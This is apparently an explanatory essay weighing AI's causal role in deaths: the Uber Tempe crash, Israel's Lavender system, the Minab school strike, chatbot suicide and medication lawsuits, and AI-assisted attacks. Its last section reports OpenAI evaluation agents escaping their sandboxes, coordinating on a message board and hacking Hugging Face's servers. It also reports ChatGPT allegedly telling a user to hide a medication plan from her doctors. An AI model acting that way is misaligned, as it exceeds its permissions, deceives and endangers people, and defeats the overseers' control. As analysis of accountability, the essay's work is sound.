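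The finding about complacency matters more for other cases. People who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it. Uber had made this more likely in late 2017 by cutting the crew of each test car from two operators to one, and its managers rarely checked the video of the operators.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The only person convicted was Vasquez, who had no say in the design of the software, the brakes or the staffing. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

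### Was it a normal accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would probably have had some sympathy for Vasquez. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. Perrow thought the operators could not have understood what the plant was doing, because several small faults had combined in a way nobody had foreseen.

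In Perrow's theory, such accidents are unavoidable in the long run if a system has two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, where one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common. He also warned that adding safety devices can make a system less safe, since each device is another part that can interact with the others.

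Uber's one-second braking delay looks like an example of this. Engineers added it to prevent needless braking, but a separate fault kept resetting the software's track of Herzberg, and the delay then used up most of the time that was left. If the software had recognised her early, the delay would hardly have mattered. The last 1.2 seconds were also tightly coupled by any standard.

But Perrow distinguished between accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions and accidents in which parts fail in ways that designers could have anticipated, and most of the Tempe crash fits the second kind. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and psychologists had known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. There was also slack before the last 1.2 seconds, because an attentive driver on a dry, lit road would have had several seconds to react. According to Fortune, Uber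 told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That claim is weaker evidence because Uber knew which crash the software had to avoid, but it suggests that the problem was fixable.

The crash seems to owe more to Uber's badly run test programme than to anything inevitable about self-driving cars. A defender of Perrow could reply that every accident looks preventable afterwards, including Three Mile Island, which began with ordinary faults and a valve that stuck open. That is true, but it is also a problem for the theory, because if there is no way to measure complexity in advance, almost any accident can be called normal once investigators find enough things that went wrong. Other researchers have objected that some complex and tightly coupled operations, such as flying jets from aircraft carriers,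 have good safety records because the people running them work hard at safety, which Uber did not do.

The later record of robotaxis supports this. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025 its researchers published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles. They reported that Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads, or a little under one per million miles compared with roughly four. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 92% lower.

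Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but outsiders can check much of it because companies must report such crashes to the federal government. The figure for human drivers has to be adjusted for minor crashes that nobody reports to the police. The study also covered too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths. American drivers kill about one person every 80 million miles, so they would be expected to cause less than one death over the distance in the study. Uber's test cars had driven perhaps three million miles when one of them killed Herzberg. If they had been as safe as human drivers, the chance of a death by then would have been about 4%. This is some evidence that they were less safe, but a single crash can't establish a rate.

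*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) uses self-driving cars as an analogy for war. It argues that people may judge deaths caused by automation more harshly than deaths caused by humans, even if autonomous weapons turn out to be safer overall. Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers using crashes per mile, but no army publishes equivalent data for air strikes, and little other evidence is available. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, though that doesn't show that the AI caused the increase.

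### Lavender

*‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, described a system that the Israeli army had used to pick out people to kill in Gaza. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and appeared in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call.

As the officers described it, Lavender used surveillance data to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People above a certain score became potential targets. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. That total depended on where the army set the cut-off, so it is not an estimate of the number of militants.

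An officer was supposed to approve each target. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on this, mainly to make sure the person was a man, and that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp", according to an extract in Longreads (2024). At that pace, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a name with a militant or had bought a militant's old phone. The officers said both of these errors happened.

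The army had reportedly checked a sample and found that about 10% of the people in it had been marked by mistake. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 markings would be errors. Nobody has published a count of how many of the wrongly marked people the army attacked, or how many died.

Even a flawless Lavender would have led to many civilian deaths, because people made the later decisions. The officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a target returned home, often to his family, according to The Conversation. A third, Habsora, proposed buildings to bomb. If a system correctly identifies a militant and an officer orders the bombing of his home while his children are asleep in it, the software has made no mistake, but it has still contributed to the deaths, because the army could not have found so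 many targets so quickly without it.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It said that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that analysts consult Lavender when choosing targets, but they disagree about whether the software itself selects them. The six officers' accounts are more believable because they are detailed and unflattering to the officers themselves, but the officers are anonymous, and no outside investigator has examined the software or its records. It is credible that Lavender played a part in the choice of targets, but how much it contributed to the deaths is unknown.

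### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a slightly different count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The toll is about three times California's threshold for a catastrophe, whatever part AI played in the strike.

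Within two weeks, American military investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake, The New York Times (2026) reported. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the main American target database still listed the site as military. By 2017, the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

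An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a tool with no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2026, planners used images that were seven years old.

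All of this could have happened without AI, even in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials used an outdated map and databases that put the embassy at its old address.

The link to AI is the Maven Smart System, software made by the company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data, and it can suggest targets and help rank them. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Planning a strike once took hours or days, but officers can use Maven to do it in minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

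Critics almost immediately blamed AI for the strike on the school. In March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign disagreed. They said that the compound was probably on a list the US had built up over decades, and that human analysts had missed the school. AI was mostly used to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. AI may have been able to catch the error, but that doesn't show what people were relying on it to do.

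In July, CNN's sources gave an account that was worse for the commanders. They said the platform for developing targets contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

In September, Bloomberg's reporters interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which also ran in the Los Angeles Times. The officials described an accumulation of small failures: gaps in the information about the site, too little time to finalise targets, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and an overreliance on AI. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated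 or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. In one, officers ignored the platform's warnings that the intelligence was old, while in the other they relied on Maven to warn them and it didn't. Both could still be true if the alerts appeared in one program and officers trusted another, or if different people were involved at different stages. Maven's records would presumably settle the matter.

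On the OECD's form, Maven's link to the deaths would be direct if it was supposed to check the age of its data, and indirect if officers merely relied on it too much. According to Palantir, Maven was not meant to do this check. After the strike, though, Palantir added a feature to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. The new feature shows that what the officers expected was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, just as Uber's revised software didn't prove anything about Vasquez.

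A but-for test gives no clear answer either. Without AI, the school would still have been in the database as a military site, and American planners might well have hit it on the first day. But without Maven, they might not have been able to hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours. With only 200 targets, they might have left a minor naval compound for later, or somebody might have had time to look at a recent photograph. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how high the site was on the target list.

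The case against the people in charge is much stronger. According to NDTV's summary of Bloomberg's findings, the Pentagon's leadership had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it. Unlike a car approaching a pedestrian, an attack on a building that has been on a list for years is not tightly coupled. The United States chose when to start the war, so it was largely responsible for the shortage of time. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That finding rests on the failure to verify the target, and would stand whether the officers had relied on software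 or paper records.

Some headlines have gone much further than the evidence, such as *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The article below that headline correctly explains that overreliance on AI was one of several contributing factors, and that the account comes from officials describing an unreleased review. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed the strike on AI or any other cause.

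The public record does not establish that AI played a role in the Minab strike, and no published official finding shows one. The best evidence is what unnamed officials told Bloomberg. Their account deserves some weight because they worked on the investigation, but they describe people trusting software too much. As The New Indian Express points out in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, nothing in the reporting shows that an AI system decided to attack the school. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that in November other former officials said AI systems in the Iran war had largely done what they were programmed to do and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

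### Open and closed investigations

The software seems to have contributed much more to the harm in Tempe than in Minab, although more than 150 times as many people died in Minab. In Tempe, the software was driving, and its errors put the car on a collision course with Herzberg. In Minab, the school could still have been on a target list without the AI. The number of deaths there depended on how many children were in the building and on the size of the warheads, not on how the building came to be on the list.

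We know this much about Tempe only because the NTSB had the car's records and the video of Vasquez, and published its findings. Readers who disagree with its statement of cause can use the same evidence to argue that Uber or the software deserved more of the blame. With Minab, they have to choose between anonymous sources, each of whom may have something to protect. Former officers involved in military AI have reasons to blame analysts, the investigators' sources may want to embarrass the Pentagon's leaders, and Palantir has contracts to keep.

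Armies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could learn from a full account of how they choose targets. But an investigator could disclose whether a warning about old data appeared on a screen, and whether anybody dismissed it, without revealing much that would help Iran. Disclosure is harder for Lavender, because publishing how it scores people would help militants avoid a high score, but the army could still release an error rate.

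Officials said the Pentagon's report on Minab had been nearly complete for months, and in October sources said its leaders intended to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing. By 22 November, the Pentagon had still not named the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional news item that draws on The Atlantic. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would make the Pentagon give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. The bill wouldn't guarantee publication, and the 30 days wouldn't begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished.

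## Chatbots in suicides and mass killings

When someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the records can run to thousands of pages, whereas outsiders have almost no records of how the school in Minab became a target. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents then found more than 3,000 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI accepts that the pages are genuine but denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and the pages alone can't establish whether it did.

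Many other people have made similar claims. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 suits against OpenAI by 4 September 2026. Thirty of them were new and concerned a single school shooting in Canada, so the number of suits is a poor guide to the number of deadly events. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued the company in one week of October, though not all of those complaints are about deaths.

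### Adam Raine

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings, that OpenAI was negligent and deceived consumers, and that these failures caused their son's death (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

According to the complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025. His parents allege that it answered his questions about methods and offered to help him write a note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued.

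The parents' lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. A chatbot that recommends a suicide helpline in every reply will also mention suicide very often, so the count can't distinguish encouragement from attempts to help, and the individual replies are much better evidence.

Matthew Raine told NBC that his son "would be here but for ChatGPT", according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025). His statement is close to the wording of the legal test for causation. OpenAI replied that the published excerpts lacked their "full context", but admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission helps the parents show that the product was flawed, but they still have to show that the flaw caused their son's death.

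OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied causing the death. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use, which required a parent's consent for anyone under 18. The last argument seems the weakest, because teenagers rarely read terms of use and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had stored that Adam was 16.

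Nobody has yet proved the central claims. The death and the text of the conversations are not in dispute, but a court would still have to find that the product was defective, that OpenAI was negligent, and that the defect or the negligence caused the suicide. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) called it an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible. An earlier case gives little guidance, because Character.AI, a rival chatbot company, agreed in January 2026 to settle with the mother of a Florida boy before a jury considered what caused his death.

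### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan's parents make a different kind of claim, about medical advice. Their daughter, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had taken an epilepsy drug for years. In November 2025 her employer, Amazon, told her it would lay her off. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in job interviews.

In January 2026 she talked with ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4o, about taking less of the drug. ChatGPT first recommended that she consult her doctor, according to Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. Her parents allege that it then drew up a schedule for stopping the drug altogether and advised her to hide the plan from her doctors. She was off the drug within about 25 days.

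Wan told ChatGPT about confusion and lost time as she reduced the dose. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found that she had raised concerns about the plan at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). On 11 February she asked about a headache, and ChatGPT called it part of her brain's recovery. She died the next day. A medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a blood test found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest level that normally works.

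Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. Their lawyers argue that ChatGPT illegally practised medicine and that OpenAI enforced its limits on reproducing copyrighted text more strictly than its limits on medical advice. OpenAI had not yet responded in court when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) appeared two days later. The company publicly called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that newer versions are better at recognising emergencies, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the claims, according to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*.

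However good the newer models are, they do not change what GPT-4o did in January. Evidence that they are safer may even help the parents, who cite an October 2025 OpenAI report which found that GPT-5 handled conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance more safely. OpenAI still kept GPT-4o available to ordinary users until 13 February, the day after Wan died.

The evidence of causation is stronger here than in Raine's case, at least going by newspaper reports. It links the schedule to the missing drug, and the missing drug to a known danger of untreated epilepsy. OpenAI can still argue that Wan had decided to stop before she asked, or that she might have died even on the full dose. The first argument is hard to reconcile with her expressing doubts 158 times.

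### The Southport Inquiry's list

In both lawsuits, the person who died was the chatbot user. Sometimes a user kills other people, an issue that came up in Britain's Southport Inquiry, a public inquiry set up after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in July 2024. According to Temple Garden Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 2 Begins* (2026), the inquiry's second phase began on 8 July 2026 and covers, among other things, how the internet influences and enables people fixated on violence.

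In November, a lawyer for the inquiry, Richard Boyle, questioned Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, about a list of more than 30 attacks and plots. According to *Southport Inquiry*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, the evidence showed that AI had "directly assisted" dozens of extremists, resulting in more than 70 deaths. The article may be unreliable, since it dates a February shooting to January.

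The figures come from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies against terrorist use of their products, but its own wording is more modest. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) describes more than 30 public cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant", involving at least 11 tools and "linked to" more than 70 deaths. Those deaths did not necessarily result from the use of a chatbot. The total appears to include everyone who died in the attacks, however little the AI contributed to each attack.

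Head Topics names four of the cases, all involving ChatGPT. The death counts in the table leave out the attackers.

| Attack | What ChatGPT reportedly did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Car bomb near the Red Fort, Delhi, November 2025 | Answered questions from a group member researching explosives, who also used YouTube | More than a dozen |
| Vehicle explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | Helped with part of the planning | None |
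| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Gave a 16-year-old a map of the school campus | None |
| School shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Discussed gun violence with the attacker, whose account OpenAI then closed | Eight |

"Assisted" covers very different kinds of help here. The map must have been nearly worthless to anyone who went to the school every day. The help with explosives could have mattered a great deal, or it could have repeated what the man had already seen on YouTube. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the Delhi group used ChatGPT for bomb-making research, but that doesn't prove the bomb would have failed without ChatGPT.

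The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, gets a smaller number because it counts only plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which extremists used generative AI for operations, not for propaganda. Its paper *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* gives the total as "at least eleven" in one sentence and analyses twelve in the next. Both this list and the larger one depend on somebody recovering the conversations and making them public, so both probably miss cases.

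Fishman told the inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was not surprising, because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. If most people who use a chatbot use ChatGPT, then most murderers who use one will too. That surely explains why ChatGPT appears on the list more often than its rivals, but it doesn't show whether its answers helped anyone to kill.

The inquiry also heard that ChatGPT had refused only 48% of requests for information about launching attacks, against 80% for other models. This comparison may be garbled, because DW, the German broadcaster, reports the 80% as the refusal rate for questions about explosives. Fishman apparently defended OpenAI's approach as "safe completions", the company's term for answers that leave out the dangerous part instead of refusing. If so, a low refusal rate would not prove that the answers were dangerous, and someone would have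 to read them to find out.

People could also get around strict refusals by using other models. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, warned the inquiry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Users can undo the training that makes such a model refuse, and no company sees what they ask it. ChatGPT may therefore be over-represented on the list partly because OpenAI keeps records that police can obtain.

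### Tumbler Ridge and the call nobody made

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home and then six people at the local secondary school, five of them children. She then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because she had used it to discuss gun violence. Some employees urged the company to tell the authorities, but it decided not to, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

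She had a second account, which OpenAI said it found only after the police had identified her as the killer. Mother Jones reports that she kept using ChatGPT until the month of the attack, including for help with weapons. If a court accepts that, the case would involve harm done by OpenAI's product as well as the company's failure to act. But the decision of June 2025 raises a separate problem, because the alleged cause of the deaths is the company's failure to make a phone call.

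OpenAI noticed the conversations, and its staff discussed them and decided not to report them. On the OECD's form, that decision looks more like a human error in running the system than a failure by the AI to act.

Fishman told the inquiry that OpenAI had not identified the "credible and imminent" planning it required before contacting the police, and that its process had since improved. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but that number can't show whether it would now report the same conversations.

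OpenAI had judged the user dangerous enough to ban but not to report. That can make sense, just as a bar can throw out a man for talking about fights without calling the police. But the landlord would recognise the man if he came back the next night, and OpenAI apparently did not recognise its banned user for eight months.

There are good arguments for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Many people write violent fiction or say things in anger, and a company that reported all of them would send armed officers to the homes of harmless teenagers. People in distress might also stop confiding in anything that could report them. But OpenAI's own employees picked out this user at the time, without the benefit of hindsight, and that counts against the company. This evidence would be weaker if the same employees also wanted to report hundreds of others who never hurt anybody. OpenAI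 could say whether they did.

People usually have no legal duty to prevent a stranger's crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company is not a psychotherapist, and if the June conversations named no target, the company would have had difficulty knowing whom to protect.

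Even if a court found a breach of duty, it would still have to decide whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to take the report seriously, find legal grounds to act, and get the guns out of her reach, and she would have had to fail to get other guns in the next eight months. If each of those four steps had an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four would be 41%. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, so the failure to report would fall just short of being a but-for cause. If each step had an 85% chance, the total would be 52%, which would meet the standard.

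Canadian police said after the shooting that they had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to take the guns again, or it might not have led them to do anything more. The families of victims are suing, and British Columbia has also sued over the failure to report, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news article from tv3.lt.

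### When the cause is speech

It is hard to prove that words caused a death, whether a machine or a person produced them. Drinking water with ten times the normal dose of chlorine will hurt almost anyone who drinks it, but the same sentence can be harmless to a million readers and do terrible damage to one, who still has to decide to act on it.

Someone who asks a chatbot about methods of suicide or murder has usually been thinking about it already, so the question and the death may both come from the same earlier despair. OpenAI makes this argument about Adam Raine. It would be harder to make about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, if his parents' account is right. They say that he had no history of mental health problems, and that over three months ChatGPT led him from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful light.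 LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reported that, according to the family, a police investigation named the personalised philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. Such support from an official body would be unusual, but the account of it comes from the family, who are suing, and teenagers can hide despair from their parents very well.

Experts told DW that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find instructions elsewhere on the internet, so his attack might have happened even without the chatbot's answer.

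The substitutes argument works better for facts than for encouragement. A search engine can supply a fact, but it can't provide four hours of agreeable conversation a day. The argument is also weak in Bowen Wan's case. If she had searched the web for how to stop her drug, she would have found repeated warnings against doing so without a doctor. The chatbot's contribution was larger because the likely substitute was safer.

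### How many deaths coincidence would produce

With enough users, some will die soon after disturbing conversations even if the chatbot affects nobody. It is possible to estimate roughly how many.

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about nine in every 100,000. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. If those users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and ChatGPT has no effect on that rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Altman made a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview and got about 1,500 a week.

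ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population. Few are very old, for example, and old people die by suicide more often than most. But even at half the world's suicide rate, 36,000 users would die by suicide each year.

Most of these people will have used ChatGPT only for everyday tasks, and their families won't sue anybody. A fairer comparison is with people who discussed suicide with it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If their risk of suicide were no higher than anyone else's, about two of them would kill themselves within the week, or roughly 108 a year. Their risk is obviously higher, and if it were 20 times higher, more than 2,000 people a year would kill themselves within a week of such a conversation.

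Each of those deaths would leave a transcript about suicide. Some would look awful, and grieving parents would read them. So even if a chatbot had never changed anybody's mind, one might expect about as many lawsuits as the several dozen that have been filed, or more.

But they are also what one might expect from a dangerous one. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 720 more suicides a year, ten times the number on the Southport list. National statistics wouldn't reveal the increase, because suicide rates change by more than that from year to year. A 1% reduction in risk would save about as many people, and none of them would know that ChatGPT had saved them.

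The calculation is also slightly too favourable to OpenAI. It ignores the possibility that some of the 1.2 million people may have reached that state partly because of the chatbot. The 0.15% also comes from OpenAI's own software, which has to detect despair in conversations where people don't always state it openly.

The same reasoning applies to epilepsy. Sudden unexpected death kills about one in 1,000 adults with the condition each year, according to Bored Panda. About 50 million people have epilepsy. If a tenth of them use ChatGPT, some 5,000 users a year would die this way by coincidence. So it isn't remarkable that a user with epilepsy died suddenly, but coincidence doesn't explain the drug level in Wan's blood or a written schedule for lowering it.

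### What a transcript can show

The fact that thousands of people die each year by falling down stairs is no defence for a man filmed pushing his wife down them. We can use a base rate to judge how surprising a death is when we know nothing else about it, but in the lawsuits we know a good deal more. The families can point to particular chatbot answers, when they arrived and what the person did next.

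Courts have previously accepted that words can cause a suicide, even when the person had long been thinking about it. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over the death of her boyfriend, who had attempted suicide before. He stopped partway through the final attempt, and she told him to continue. The judge based the verdict on that moment, when the boyfriend had changed his mind and might well have lived if she had said nothing.

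By this standard, the most important line in the Raine transcripts may be the one about leaving a sign for someone to find. Someone who wants to be stopped hasn't made a final decision, so a different answer might have mattered. The detailed answers about methods are more shocking but are weaker evidence of causation, because Raine could have found that information elsewhere. Similarly, each of Wan's 158 doubts was a chance for ChatGPT to send her back to her doctor.

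But accurate excerpts can make a chatbot look better or worse than the full record does, as the Florida State University shooting shows. A gunman killed two people and injured six there on 17 April 2025. The student charged with the murders has pleaded not guilty. For Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), a reporter read all of the more than 6,600 messages he had sent ChatGPT over a year. ChatGPT had answered his despair with sympathy and suggested crisis hotlines. In the last three hours before the attack, it also answered eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings.

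He asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and it gave the lunch hours, which any student could have guessed. The timing of his questions is more significant, since a person reading them in order might have realised what was coming. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. OpenAI denied the allegations.

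To settle an individual case, a court would need the whole conversation and good evidence of what the person intended before the conversation started, such as medical records, diaries, web searches and messages to friends. In Raine's case, that evidence would test OpenAI's claim that his suicidal thoughts went back years. In Wan's case, it would show whether she had already decided to stop taking her drug. Doctors could also estimate how much stopping it raised her risk of death in those weeks.

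Engineers could then rerun the old model from the same points in the conversation. Chatbots vary their answers, so a single run would prove little, but a thousand of each model would show how often GPT-4o reassured a user with Wan's symptoms and how often a newer model told her to call a doctor. If the newer model gave that advice 990 times and GPT-4o gave it 200 times, the parents would have good evidence that a safer product was possible. They would still have to persuade a jury that Wan would have called a doctor.

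None of this would show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. OpenAI could find out more than anyone else, because it can give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Suppose each of two versions went to 100 million people for a year. If the versions were equally safe, about 9,000 people in each group would kill themselves, and chance alone would rarely make the two totals differ by more than about 260. A version that raised the risk by 5% would cause 450 extra deaths, which researchers could detect.

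Researchers would have to match accounts to death records in many countries, which raises privacy problems, and no ethics board would let a company keep a version in use once it suspected the version was killing people. The comparison would also only rank chatbots against each other. To compare using a chatbot with not using one, researchers would need something like a long outage or a national ban, and would have to allow for people switching to a rival.

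## The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face

In the chatbot cases, a person always decided whether to act on what the chatbot wrote. In July 2026, however, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without being told to. OpenAI took a week to find out. The break-in injured nobody. Both companies had detailed records, so there is little doubt that AI did it, but people disagree about what sort of event it was.

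### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. It also ran the models without some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the most the models could do.

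Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used as the task required. ExploitGym's makers put the share at 30–40%. In its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI says no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate for six days, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They reported that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release and had trained to be very persistent. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

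### The break-in

On 8 July, some of the agents got onto the internet. That evening, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared internal service, where other agents found it. Within three hours, 53 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. But of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

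The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents that were low on computing budget to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks.

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day, agents used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but couldn't identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

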